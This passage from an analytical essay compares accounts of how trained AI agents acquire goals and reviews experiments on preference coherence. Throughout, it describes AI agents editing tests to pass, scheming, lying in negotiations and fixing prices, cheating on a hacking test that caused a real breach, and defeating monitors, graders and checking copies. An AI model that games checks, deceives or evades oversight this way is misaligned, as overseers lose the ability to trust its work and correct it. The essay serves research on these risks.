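But Marks and colleagues also found a preference that affects more than the Assistant's own words. They wrote a user's message that offered an easy probability problem if a coin landed heads and asked for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message from just before the result, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the message, the model before post-training typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore made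 the model something other than a neutral predictor of text. The model may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may also have influenced how it predicts everything else.

### Why goals might not stay close to human ones

RL can produce agents without human examples. Networks that began with random settings have learned through RL alone to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues nevertheless expect post-training to reuse personas, because pretraining has already taught the model to simulate agents with many goals. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

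This argument is strongest when training rewards things a helpful person might do. It is weaker for work no person has ever done, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once, and it weakens as RL grows relative to pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that the persona model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an intuition.

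*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, accepts the persona selection model but argues that it will fail for superintelligent AI. A friendly persona can stop a robot from kicking a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine, because human text shows what a friendly person would do. A superintelligence would face choices that involve concepts no human has had. The persona would have to develop new values for these, and it would do so through huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems, which is not how people would choose to grow wiser.

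One commenter replied that a model will not suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, since the motives that training has strengthened should mostly persist. Another pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superhuman role models either. If the first commenter is right, an abrupt change of character is less likely. But even if kindness persists, it may not determine what to do in cases that no kind person has considered.

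Human goals can also be dangerous. *Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, notes that pretraining text includes people who want to destroy the world, and that a model may learn to avoid shutdown from the ordinary human wish not to die. LawZero argues that pretraining introduces such goals and RL then strengthens them. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations, as people have done for centuries.

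Developers may be able to improve the set of characters a model can draw on. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. This result supports both the account and LawZero's worry about what the pretraining text contains.

### New mathematics

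AI mathematics has refuted a strict version of the interpolation account, which says that AI can produce only what people have already written, or averages of it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model could not have copied the result, because nobody had found it in the previous eighty years.

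One can still call such a proof interpolation if it combines known techniques in a new way, as many human proofs do. But interpolation in this loose sense no longer puts a useful limit on what AI can do. If new combinations of familiar steps can settle a famous problem, they might also produce a new kind of cyberattack.

The proof reveals much less about motives. A model could produce it while playing a devoted mathematician, seeking a high score or acting from habit. To tell the first two apart, researchers could let a model discover that its proof checker accepts a certain false step. A model playing the mathematician should report the fault, while one seeking a high score should exploit it if it expects no one to notice.

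The result does remove one argument for human-like goals, that everything an AI system does must stay close to its training text. Its abilities can go beyond what people have achieved, so its goals might also move away from human ones. But a model could learn superhuman mathematics from RL and still have the motives of a character it learned in pretraining.

### What would count against the account

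For the software agent with the failing test suite, the account's predictions depend on the character. A conscientious engineer would leave the tests alone and report any failures it could not fix. A corner-cutter would edit the tests, but would probably stop if it learned that the company will rerun the original tests, as a person would. If the company may cancel the project, a character based on an ordinary employee might hurry or ask for more time, while one based on a rogue AI from fiction might try to stay in operation. Changing how the instructions describe the agent should therefore change what it does, even if the task, the grader and the consequences stay the same.

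If a language model competently pursued the same unusual goal whichever character it played, that would be strong evidence against the persona selection model. For instance, it might try to obtain computing power as a helpful assistant, as a pirate in a story, and when continuing a list of recipes with no character. The evidence would be stronger if the goal was rare in the pretraining text and the internal activity behind it had first appeared during RL.

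Researchers could also pretrain two copies of a model on different stories about AI and then give both the same RL. If the copies still behaved differently in new situations after a lot of RL, this would suggest that their motives came partly from the stories. If the difference shrank steadily as RL increased, and both copies ended up with the same goals, the stories would explain how the copies started out but not their final goals.

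## Where the accounts agree and which risks each predicts

All six accounts can explain why a software agent would edit its company's tests. Their predictions differ more about what the agent would do if the project were under threat or if nobody were grading the work.

### Forecasts for the software agent

The table applies each account to the agent that has to make a failing test suite pass by evening. It assumes the grader in training checked only whether the tests passed. In the last column, nobody will score the work or use it for training, and the agent knows this. The selection account has three rows because it allows for three kinds of motive.

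| Account | Editable tests | Possible cancellation | No grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No definite forecast without its utility function. Edits if it wants passing tests and editing is the surest way to get them | Protects the project if cancellation would frustrate its goal and protection takes little effort | No change, unless its goal concerns the score |
| Equilibrium | No definite forecast without the parts' payoffs and fallbacks | Changes its behaviour if the news changes a part's fallback | No definite forecast |
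| Control loops | Edits if it controls the number of reported failures; repairs if it controls whether the code works | Ignores the news unless it disturbs a controlled quantity | No change, unless it controls the score |
| Selection: fitness-seeker | Edits if this raises its score or keeps it in use | Hurries to finish, or tries to stay in use | No definite forecast |
| Selection: schemer | Edits if this helps it keep its influence | Protects the project if it is useful for a long-term goal | Seeks power if it sees a good opportunity |
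| Selection: kludge | Edits, because editing worked in training | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| Shard theory | Usually edits with the error message in view; usually repairs with the guidelines in view | Ignores the news unless it affects an active shard | No change, unless signs of a grader activated a shard |
| Interpolation | No definite forecast without the character. A conscientious engineer repairs; a corner-cutter edits | An ordinary employee asks for more time; a rogue AI from fiction tries to stay in operation | The engineer does the same; the corner-cutter takes less care |

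The selection account gives the firmest forecasts about editing because it starts from the grader, which the company knows. Most of the other accounts start from something inside the agent, such as its set points, which the company would first have to find out.

The equilibrium account can produce a surprising forecast about cancellation. In the earlier example, a script that submits the agent's work at six o'clock gives the delivery part a fallback of 5, and the agent edits the tests about 46% of the time. Suppose the company now warns that it may cancel the project if the work submitted at six is a muddle, and the agent puts the chance of this at one half. If delivery gets only 1 from a cancelled project, its fallback drops to 3. For a lottery that edits with probability $p$ and otherwise repairs and reports, the Nash product becomes

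$$(3+3p)(5-4p) = 15 + 3p - 12p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 1/8$. The agent now edits the tests only 12.5% of the time, so the threat has made it more honest. A maximiser with fixed weights would ignore this threat.

The last column is hardest to fill in for an agent that wants a high score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that such an agent might act as though it could still be in training, fall back on its other motives, or start to reconsider what it wants, with unpredictable results. As *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out, a model may behave well only because it thinks the grader wants it to, and this behaviour may not carry over to a situation with no clear grader. The agent may also suspect that someone is grading it when nobody is. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task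 describes, whether in training, tests or real use.

A real incident in July 2026 raised similar questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI traced a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to one of its own models. The model was trying to cheat on a test of its hacking skills. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes ways to find out why it did this. Researchers could tell the model that they will watch it closely. If it then misbehaves less, it probably knows that they object. They could also teach it that the grader rewards one action but a different action would get it deployed, then see which it chooses.

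### The risks

If agents have long-term aims about the world, the main risk on the coherence account is that they will persistently seek power. On the selection account, this is the main risk from schemers. Mallen argues in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that one can forecast such power-seeking without knowing a schemer's goal.

Agents that only want a high score are less dangerous at first. Redwood Research notes that people can satisfy them easily, that one copy has no reason to work for another's score, and that they often misbehave visibly because they cannot wait for a better opportunity. But a sufficiently capable score-seeker might decide that taking control is a more reliable way to secure its score than trusting people. The risk depends heavily on how long the agent thinks its task is. An agent that treats a year's work as a single task has far more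 opportunity to take control than one whose score covers a single evening of edits.

An agent can also game evaluations without any ambition, by doing good work only where someone might check it. Redwood Research considers this the main near-term danger from fitness-seekers, because companies increasingly rely on AI to do AI research. It is fairly easy to check whether a change improves a model's benchmark score, but much harder to check whether an argument for the model's safety is sound. Such agents could therefore speed up capabilities research while producing safety research that only looks good. Poor work on hard-to-check tasks is weak evidence of this motive, though, since an agent that got little useful feedback on such tasks may simply be bad at them.

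The most distinctive risk that shard theory predicts is a failure triggered by context. For example, an agent might edit tests only when it sees a certain error message. Kludges can fail in the same way. A company could run many evaluations and still miss the problem if none of them included the trigger.

The interpolation account predicts that a model could portray harmful characters. Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage its developer. A model might also continue a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, even though the assistant has no such plan at the start. Tests of the character's present intentions would not reveal this risk.

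On the control-loop account, an agent can cause harm even if its set point is harmless. Suppose test reports arrive an hour late. The agent sees ten failures and fixes the cause, but the next report still shows ten, so it makes a second change that breaks the code again. Such unstable control could leave the software worse than the agent found it.

Finally, an agent may cause accidents because it is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important than research on constraining a perfect optimiser.

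Critics dispute this conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the experiments do not support forecasts about superintelligent AI, and the research team conceded in a reply that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Tech Policy Press' *the blind spot in ai safety* accepts the observations but denies that they justify putting accident prevention ahead of constraining misaligned goals. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, which need different fixes. The case for preparing for accidents is good, but it gives little reason to stop preparing for agents that consistently pursue bad goals.

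### Why a safety measure can fail

Repeating a task is a natural remedy for inconsistency. If an agent goes wrong independently in 10% of attempts, a majority of three attempts goes wrong only

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$$

of the time. But if the agent edits the tests because it wants them to pass, all three attempts will probably contain the same edit, and the vote will approve it. Repetition is also little use when the first attempt does something irreversible.

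Companies can also have one copy of a model check another's work. If the model wants a high score, the checking copy has good reason to report bad edits and gains nothing by hiding them. If the model is a schemer, the two copies may share a long-term goal that gives the checker a reason to stay silent. If the model edits tests out of habit, the checker may not see anything wrong with the edits.

The selection account supports using better graders, including ones that score the steps of a task as well as its result. These should make models less likely to get tests to pass by any means. Mallen points out that better graders do not make schemers any less likely, since schemers will take whatever steps the grader rewards. Removing every model that fails a safety test has a similar weakness, because it selects for models that know how to pass.

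Redwood Research proposes that companies give score-seekers most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. For example, a software agent guaranteed full marks would have less reason to edit the tests. The guarantee would not stop an agent that edits tests out of habit, and a schemer would take the marks and still want power.

If behaviour depends on character, developers should add stories about admirable AI to the training text and avoid rewarding lies. For example, Marks and colleagues recommend training an assistant to say it can't reveal confidential instructions rather than pretend it doesn't know them. They also expect researchers to be able to recognise dangerous traits such as paranoia inside the model, because these would resemble the traits of human characters. As *are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes, the effect of such measures depends on how much of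 the model's behaviour its character explains.

Both the selection and interpolation accounts support inoculation prompting, where developers permit a bad behaviour during training. Redwood Research warns that this could encourage scheming, because it makes the idea of protecting its motives from training very prominent to the model.

The coherence account favours giving agents small tasks with clear endings, because power is of little use in them. But an agent's habits can still cause trouble in a small task, and dividing a large project among many agents makes it harder to coordinate. On the shard account, the company should keep its guidelines where the agent can see them, though this will not stop an agent that plans around them.

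If the agent is a coalition, the company could strengthen the part of it that favours honesty by letting the agent hand unfinished work to a person without penalty. An agent that seeks high scores might use the same rule to avoid every difficult task. Faster test reports would make a control loop more stable, but they would also help an agent with a bad goal achieve that goal.

### What the accounts share

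All the accounts allow that good behaviour in training can have more than one cause. An agent may not edit the tests because it cares about the code, because it expects a check, or because it has never seen the message that would trigger an edit. Bad behaviour can also have different causes. Mallen suggests that when training rewards a well-meaning model for cheating, the model may come to believe that its developers want it to cheat. Telling this model that they don't could stop the cheating, whereas a score-seeker may already know this and not care.

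The accounts are also compatible with goals that are dangerous only in some contexts. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others. Mallen uses this to question the assumption that a scheming AI must have the same long-term goal everywhere, but allows that the model may care about both all the time. Either way, an agent whose dangerous goal is usually inactive can still do lasting harm when that goal becomes active.

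An agent also doesn't need to be consistent to do great damage. If an agent deletes a customer's database in one run out of 1,000, for no consistent reason, a company that runs it 10,000 times a day will lose about ten databases daily. More capable agents could do worse. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* says that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. The commenter adds that humans may be less coherent than nematodes, which are tiny worms, but a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans.

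### How the accounts combine

Selection can explain where shards come from, since a kludge of context-dependent aims is much the same as a set of shards. Mallen suggests that if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one aim for each kind could be enough to get the highest scores. More varied training favours general motives, because when a model has no ready-made aim for a new task but can work out what will score well, training strengthens whatever motive led it to work that out.

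Pretraining can supply the patterns that selection acts on. With several patterns, the solution to the replicator equation becomes

$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{S_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{S_j t}},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pattern $i$ and $S_i$ is its average score. Suppose pretraining leaves an agent that acts as a conscientious engineer in 90% of attempts, a corner-cutter in 9% and a saboteur in 1%. The corner-cutter and the saboteur both edit the tests, and each scores 0.1 more than the engineer. At $t = 46$, the engineer's share has fallen to about 8%, the corner-cutter's has risen to 83% and the saboteur's to 9%. RL has made editing common, but there are still nine corner-cutting attempts for every sabotaging one, just as there were after pretraining.

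Bargaining could then reconcile the agent's aims. If so, shard theory would describe the agent well early on, but the coherence account would describe it better later. Control loops could describe how the agent pursues its aims at either stage.

This combination is plausible, but it has limits. Mallen grants that the selection account will forecast badly if each step of training depends heavily on what the model has already learned. For example, an agent that the grader catches editing tests a few times early on may never try a subtler edit that would have scored well. Some of the accounts' claims contradict each other. If a model has no goals except those of the character it plays, no schemer can be hiding behind that character. A forecaster who combines accounts also has to say in advance which mechanism will dominate at which stage, since otherwise the combination can explain any result.

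### Three disagreements that evidence can address

The first disagreement is about whether coherence grows with capability. Companies want agents that can finish long projects, which gives them a strong reason to train out self-defeating behaviour. But new abilities can make an agent less integrated. A student who has just learned a theorem can solve more problems, yet may not see how it relates to anything else they know. Researchers can test whether more capable models have more consistent preferences, and should test separately whether they repeat the same mistakes, because one can change without the other.

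People also disagree about what drives a model's behaviour after training. It could be a wish for reward, habits tied to certain contexts, or a character from the pretraining text. OpenAI found that a model's honesty in some tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, which is hard to explain by fixed habits alone. Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time: the model's beliefs about the grader, the cues on its screen, or the description of its character.

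The third disagreement is about whether goals persist and merge. The equilibrium account allows for a lasting settlement, and a stable character might keep much the same values throughout. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to have an advantage over short-term ones when copies of an agent share notes, because an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others. Continued training during use would leave less room for such drift, but it could also teach the agent to treat its whole period of use as one task. Redwood Research proposes testing how easily goals spread by giving a team of testers control of a small, possibly random share of an AI system's actions. The testers would try to cause a safety failure elsewhere in the system, for example by spreading a harmful goal to other copies.

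## Do models become more coherent as they become more capable?

On the coherence account, more capable agents should have more consistent preferences and act on them more reliably. Researchers have tested this with four different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

- Consistent stated preferences: when a model states which of two outcomes it prefers, its answers fit a single ranking.
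- Resistance to sure-loss bets: nobody can bet against the probabilities a model states and profit whatever happens.
- Action that follows stated preferences: a model works harder for outcomes that it claims to prefer.
- Low error-incoherence: when a model makes mistakes, it makes the same ones on every attempt.

### Consistent stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues started much of the recent debate with *Utility Engineering* (2025), which claimed that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome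 over the other.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They treated the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To find how often a model should choose outcome $x$ over outcome $y$, first calculate

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The predicted chance of choosing one outcome over another is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If the two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, then $z = 1$ and the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time.

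The more capable the model, the better these functions predicted its answers. The probability that three outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

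A cycle rate below 1% is low, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 cycles for a trader to look for. These models are much more consistent than random choosers, but still some way from being impossible to exploit.

The forced choice also limits what the experiment can show about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model with a preferential gap between two outcomes still had to choose one. The results therefore don't weaken Thornley's argument that capable agents might keep such gaps.

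In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). The trend was weaker once the researchers allowed for some models' tendency to choose an option by its position, especially with tasks from professional jobs. This is still better evidence for the trend than the original experiment's stated preferences between imaginary outcomes, because the choices determined what the models did next.

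A model can pass some tests of consistency and fail others. The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, and most had nearly complete preferences. But they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two.

### Making an option better

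A ranking that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes gradually better. If you prefer a decent generator to a holiday, you should normally prefer an excellent generator to the same holiday.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave "ladders" of seven tiers. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Each model compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the options in each order half the time. Let $p_t$ be the share of trials in which the model preferred tier $t$ to a given statement. The model passes on that ladder and statement if

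$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

Strict monotonicity is the percentage of the 3,000 combinations of ladder and statement on which a model passes. These are the results for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, which here means writing out a chain of thought before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
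| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning beat GPT-5.4 without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

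When models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so confusion about which tier was better cannot explain most of the failures. A model could therefore have cyclic preferences, preferring tier 5 to tier 4, tier 4 to some other statement, and that statement to tier 5.

The ranking of the models is less certain, because a model also passes if it makes the same choice at every tier. A constant choice is reasonable when even the worst tier beats the other statement, but a model that ignored the tiers would pass too. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

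At the other extreme, a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining scored 10.1%, although 87.4% of its curves had a reliable trend. The researchers scored this model from the probabilities it gave each answer, so tiny dips probably counted as failures. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from flatter curves. These points don't explain why capable models so often rated a better outcome lower, though Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been unable to distinguish some neighbouring tiers.

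Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found evidence that reasoning helps. They tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and models from several families satisfied the axioms more often when allowed to think first. With thinking on, a small Qwen3 model chose between gambles almost exactly by their expected value. But when a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

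### One ranking or several

Fitting a single utility function treats a model's inconsistent answers as noise. This assumption has a testable consequence. Suppose a model chooses $i$ over $j$, and $j$ over $k$, at least half the time. If random noise around one ranking causes all its inconsistency, then

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. The model should choose $i$ over $k$ at least as reliably as it makes either of the easier choices.

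In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models and found inconsistencies in their preferences too large to be explained by noise in nearly every case. For example, they asked GPT-OSS 20B which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

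A mixture of several consistent rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for judging which jokes were funnier. This gives some support to the equilibrium account, since a model with several rankings behaves like an agent with several parts. But the mixture picks a ranking at random rather than through bargaining, and the experiment does not show that the rankings respond to one another.

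The rankings may not represent values. It took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people, even though there is only one correct order of cities by population. Competing ways of guessing seem a more likely explanation for this than competing values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, 10 dollars should make up for swapping the first for the second. The models' figures were too inconsistent in this respect for a single utility function to summarise them.

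### Sure-loss bets

An expected-utility maximiser also needs consistent beliefs. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turned this theorem into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

Models were given 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would be within a certain range. They answered 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question asked in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to a small move in either direction.

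A bettor can profit from this gap by buying a third of a one-dollar bet on each of the first two events and selling a third of a bet on the combined event. The bettor pays about 26.1 cents and receives about 27.2. The later payments cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

In general, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i),$$

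where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst possible outcome as profitable as possible.

Among 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. If accuracy is a fair proxy for capability, this supports the prediction that coherence and capability rise together. Coherence doesn't guarantee capability, though, since a forecaster who was certain of one absurd outcome would be perfectly coherent.

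Andrews and Sarkar then investigated what made GPT-OSS-120B inconsistent. Questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the guaranteed profit. Irrelevant remarks from the user also increased it, in the worst cases about tenfold. In one such remark, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Across five repetitions, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so randomness was not the main cause.

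When the model saw all 14 questions at once, however, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This fits one of AI Impacts' conditions, that an agent must be able to detect an inconsistency to make itself coherent. In separate sessions, the model couldn't do this because it had no access to its other answers. An agent that keeps a record of its forecasts might therefore be much harder to exploit than the same model without one, though this experiment covered only one model and one kind of question.

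### Preferences that do not motivate

The forecast that coherent agents will seek power assumes that they act on their preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer.

The researchers first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The models chose between outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or religions, saving animals, and adopting government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so by the usual measure the models had highly coherent preferences.

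The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked highly and another for one it ranked low. A panel of three other models judged which version was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

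The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger gaps in utility had no effect, and the models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when no prize was stated. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either.

When a plea for effort was added and the outcome was kept the same, the resulting version won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" also helped, giving a win rate of 61.2%. These results suggest that the models were capable of better work than they had been producing, and that the judges could tell the difference.

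Perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor. But they did not ignore the promises altogether, since their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. Work written under that condition won only 40.5% of the time against versions with no stated prize. This could be a habit from safety training, because developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes.

The result is strong evidence against treating a model's fitted utilities as a list of things it will try to achieve. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because Zhou and Ackerman left out the newest frontier models due to their cost, and because a model has few ways to pursue an outcome in a single piece of writing. An agent trained for months on long business tasks might behave differently.

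### Bias and variance

A model's mistakes can also show how consistent it is. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their error into two parts. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{Variance}_q}{\sum_q \text{Error}_q},$$

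where the sums are over all questions $q$.

Suppose two models repeatedly take a test of ten questions, each with four options, and both give wrong answers 30% of the time. The first gives the same answers every time, seven right and three wrong. On each question, the second chooses the right answer in 70% of attempts and each of the three wrong options in 10%.

To calculate the error, write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2, so both models have an average error of 0.6. The first model never varies, so its error-incoherence is zero. The second model's average answer puts 0.7 on the right option and 0.1 on each of the others, which gives

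$$\text{Bias}^2 = 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.12, \qquad \text{Variance} = 0.6 - 0.12 = 0.48.$$

Its error-incoherence is therefore 80%. Averaging four independent attempts would cut its variance to 0.12 and its error-incoherence to 50%, but would not help the first model. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this calculation based on logarithms, and the simpler version used here gave similar results.

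Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. In every setting, when models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors came from variance.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual for that question had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, despite being about as accurate. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be a sign that a model is struggling, which would be compatible with the evidence that reasoning makes stated preferences more consistent.

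Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest, where the data were noisy.

Size had a clearer effect in a synthetic experiment. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

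As theory predicts, averaging $E$ attempts (ensembling) by o4-mini on science questions reduced variance in proportion to $1/E$ and left bias unchanged, for up to 32 attempts.

### The dispute over the "Hot Mess" paper

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance has little to do with pursuing goals. For example, error-incoherence is high for a model whose rare mistakes are random and zero for a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. A commenter added that the measure could count acting randomly as incoherence even in games where it is the best strategy.

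The opposite problem seems at least as serious. An agent can pursue a bad goal consistently while varying its methods. For example, a software agent might always try to make its test suite pass, but edit a different part of the code each time. Hägele and colleagues measured errors in software repair by which tests each attempt passed, so they might count this agent's errors as mostly variance even though its goal never changed.

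Critics also doubt that the experiments support the paper's conclusion about how advanced AI will fail. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The small networks in the synthetic experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about whether a capable model would have the wrong goal. Long attempts may also vary more than short ones because a short argument can support only one or two answers to a question while longer arguments can support more, which would be true whoever does the reasoning.

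The paper also argues from theory that hardly any possible dynamical systems would optimise a fixed goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that hardly any would write grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do. This is a good reply because companies deliberately train agents to finish long tasks.

In a reply, the research team accepted some of the criticism. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and noted that they had not studied how many errors models make or whether the errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" but keeps its forecast of industrial accidents.

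David Johnston, a commenter, argued that the measure is relevant. He said that if training makes a model's skills carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do, the model should fail competently and in the same way each time, as the coin runner did. Inconsistent failures would be some evidence against that kind of misalignment. The essay's author replied that a deceptive schemer could look erratic but friendly while researchers were measuring it. Johnston seems right that inconsistent failures count against this kind of misalignment, but the evidence is weak because exam questions and software repairs give a model few chances to reveal an unwanted goal.

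### What the results imply for the coherence account

The coherence account has gained some support. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, both when they only stated their preferences and when they had to carry out the tasks they chose. Reasoning usually made choices more consistent, and the more accurate forecasters were harder to exploit. These findings make a pressure towards coherence plausible, at least when a model can see how its choices are related.

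The experiments do not show that size alone produces coherence, or that the result is a single utility function. On the ladders, a medium-sized model scored higher than a larger one from the same family, and several rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. None of the experiments tested for the preferential gaps that Thornley describes.

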